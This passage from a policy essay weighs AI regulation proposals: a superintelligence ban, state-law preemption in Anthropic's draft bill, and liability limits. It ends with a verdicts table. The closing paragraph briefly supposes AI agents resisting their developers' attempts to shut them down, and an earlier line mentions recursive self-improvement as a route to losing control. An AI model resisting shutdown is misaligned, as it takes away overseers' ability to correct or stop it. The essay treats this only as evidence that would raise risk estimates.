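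Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban in advance is the right kind of rule for an irreversible harm, since fines afterward would be useless. But the Act's sponsors have to show that the risk is high enough to justify a halt, and a list of precursor traits could cover useful systems that already exist. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would be less restrictive and would target the process by which people might lose control, though legislators would have to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI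 to write code.

### Do warnings of catastrophe help companies escape the law?

In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, Teachout sharply criticizes the companies for warning of products capable of mass destruction and then asking for relief from ordinary law. She gives three reasons for these requests: the companies grew out of an internet industry that Congress had shielded from lawsuits, their experts on risk know little law, and immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. She also expects the companies to find new regulators easier to control than old ones.

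In the Capitol Forum piece, Teachout wants Congress to add new safety laws to existing law, with more rights for private people to sue and more protection for whistleblowers. She argues that spreading enforcement among many states and private plaintiffs protects the public if companies capture the federal government.

The companies answer that they have asked for duties as well as relief from regulation. In June, according to the Miami Herald, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law and called for independent safety tests of the most powerful models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying after the leak that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also called the draft's preemption wording "not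 precise enough" and promised to revise it. OpenAI has said safety rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

Teachout's charge fits some requests much better than others. A company that asks for audits is accepting a burden, and one that asks Congress to replace three similar state laws with one stricter law may only want consistency. But according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. That goes beyond consistency, because it would remove a remedy that general law might already provide, possibly including the order the nonprofits want. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable state laws. On this point, as Teachout argues, the danger is a reason to keep existing remedies.

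I find her less convincing on liability. She expects investors to avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits, so companies won't build them. But investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion after Amodei publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four. Taking everything the company was worth would cover only 7 percent of the pandemic's $13 trillion cost. Investors have a reason to price in that 7 percent and ignore the rest, as with the judgment-proof firm in Step 4.

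### Verdicts

| Exception | Difference that matters | Who must prove what | Is liability enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Only the developer sees dangers that arise before a sale | Developer, by disclosing what it knows | No, most of these incidents injure nobody | Keep, with larger fines |
| Audits by licensed evaluators | The model's abilities cross every sector | Developer, to an outside expert | No, the largest losses exceed any firm's assets | Adopt for the largest developers |
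| Emergency suspension | Some harms are irreversible | Government, with quick review by a judge | No, it would come too late | Adopt |
| Blocking state courts and general laws | None | Company, to show that these laws do more harm than good | Removing it would make the gap worse | Refuse |
| A general halt or ban | People might be unable to regain control | Those who want it | No | Not on present evidence |

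New results could change the last verdict. If researchers repeated the laboratory trial with current models and a quarter of the novices finished, or if agents outside a test resisted their developers' attempts to shut them down, risk estimates would have to rise. The audits should therefore include such experiments, and the evaluators should publish the results in enough detail for legislators to use without enabling anyone to copy the experiments.
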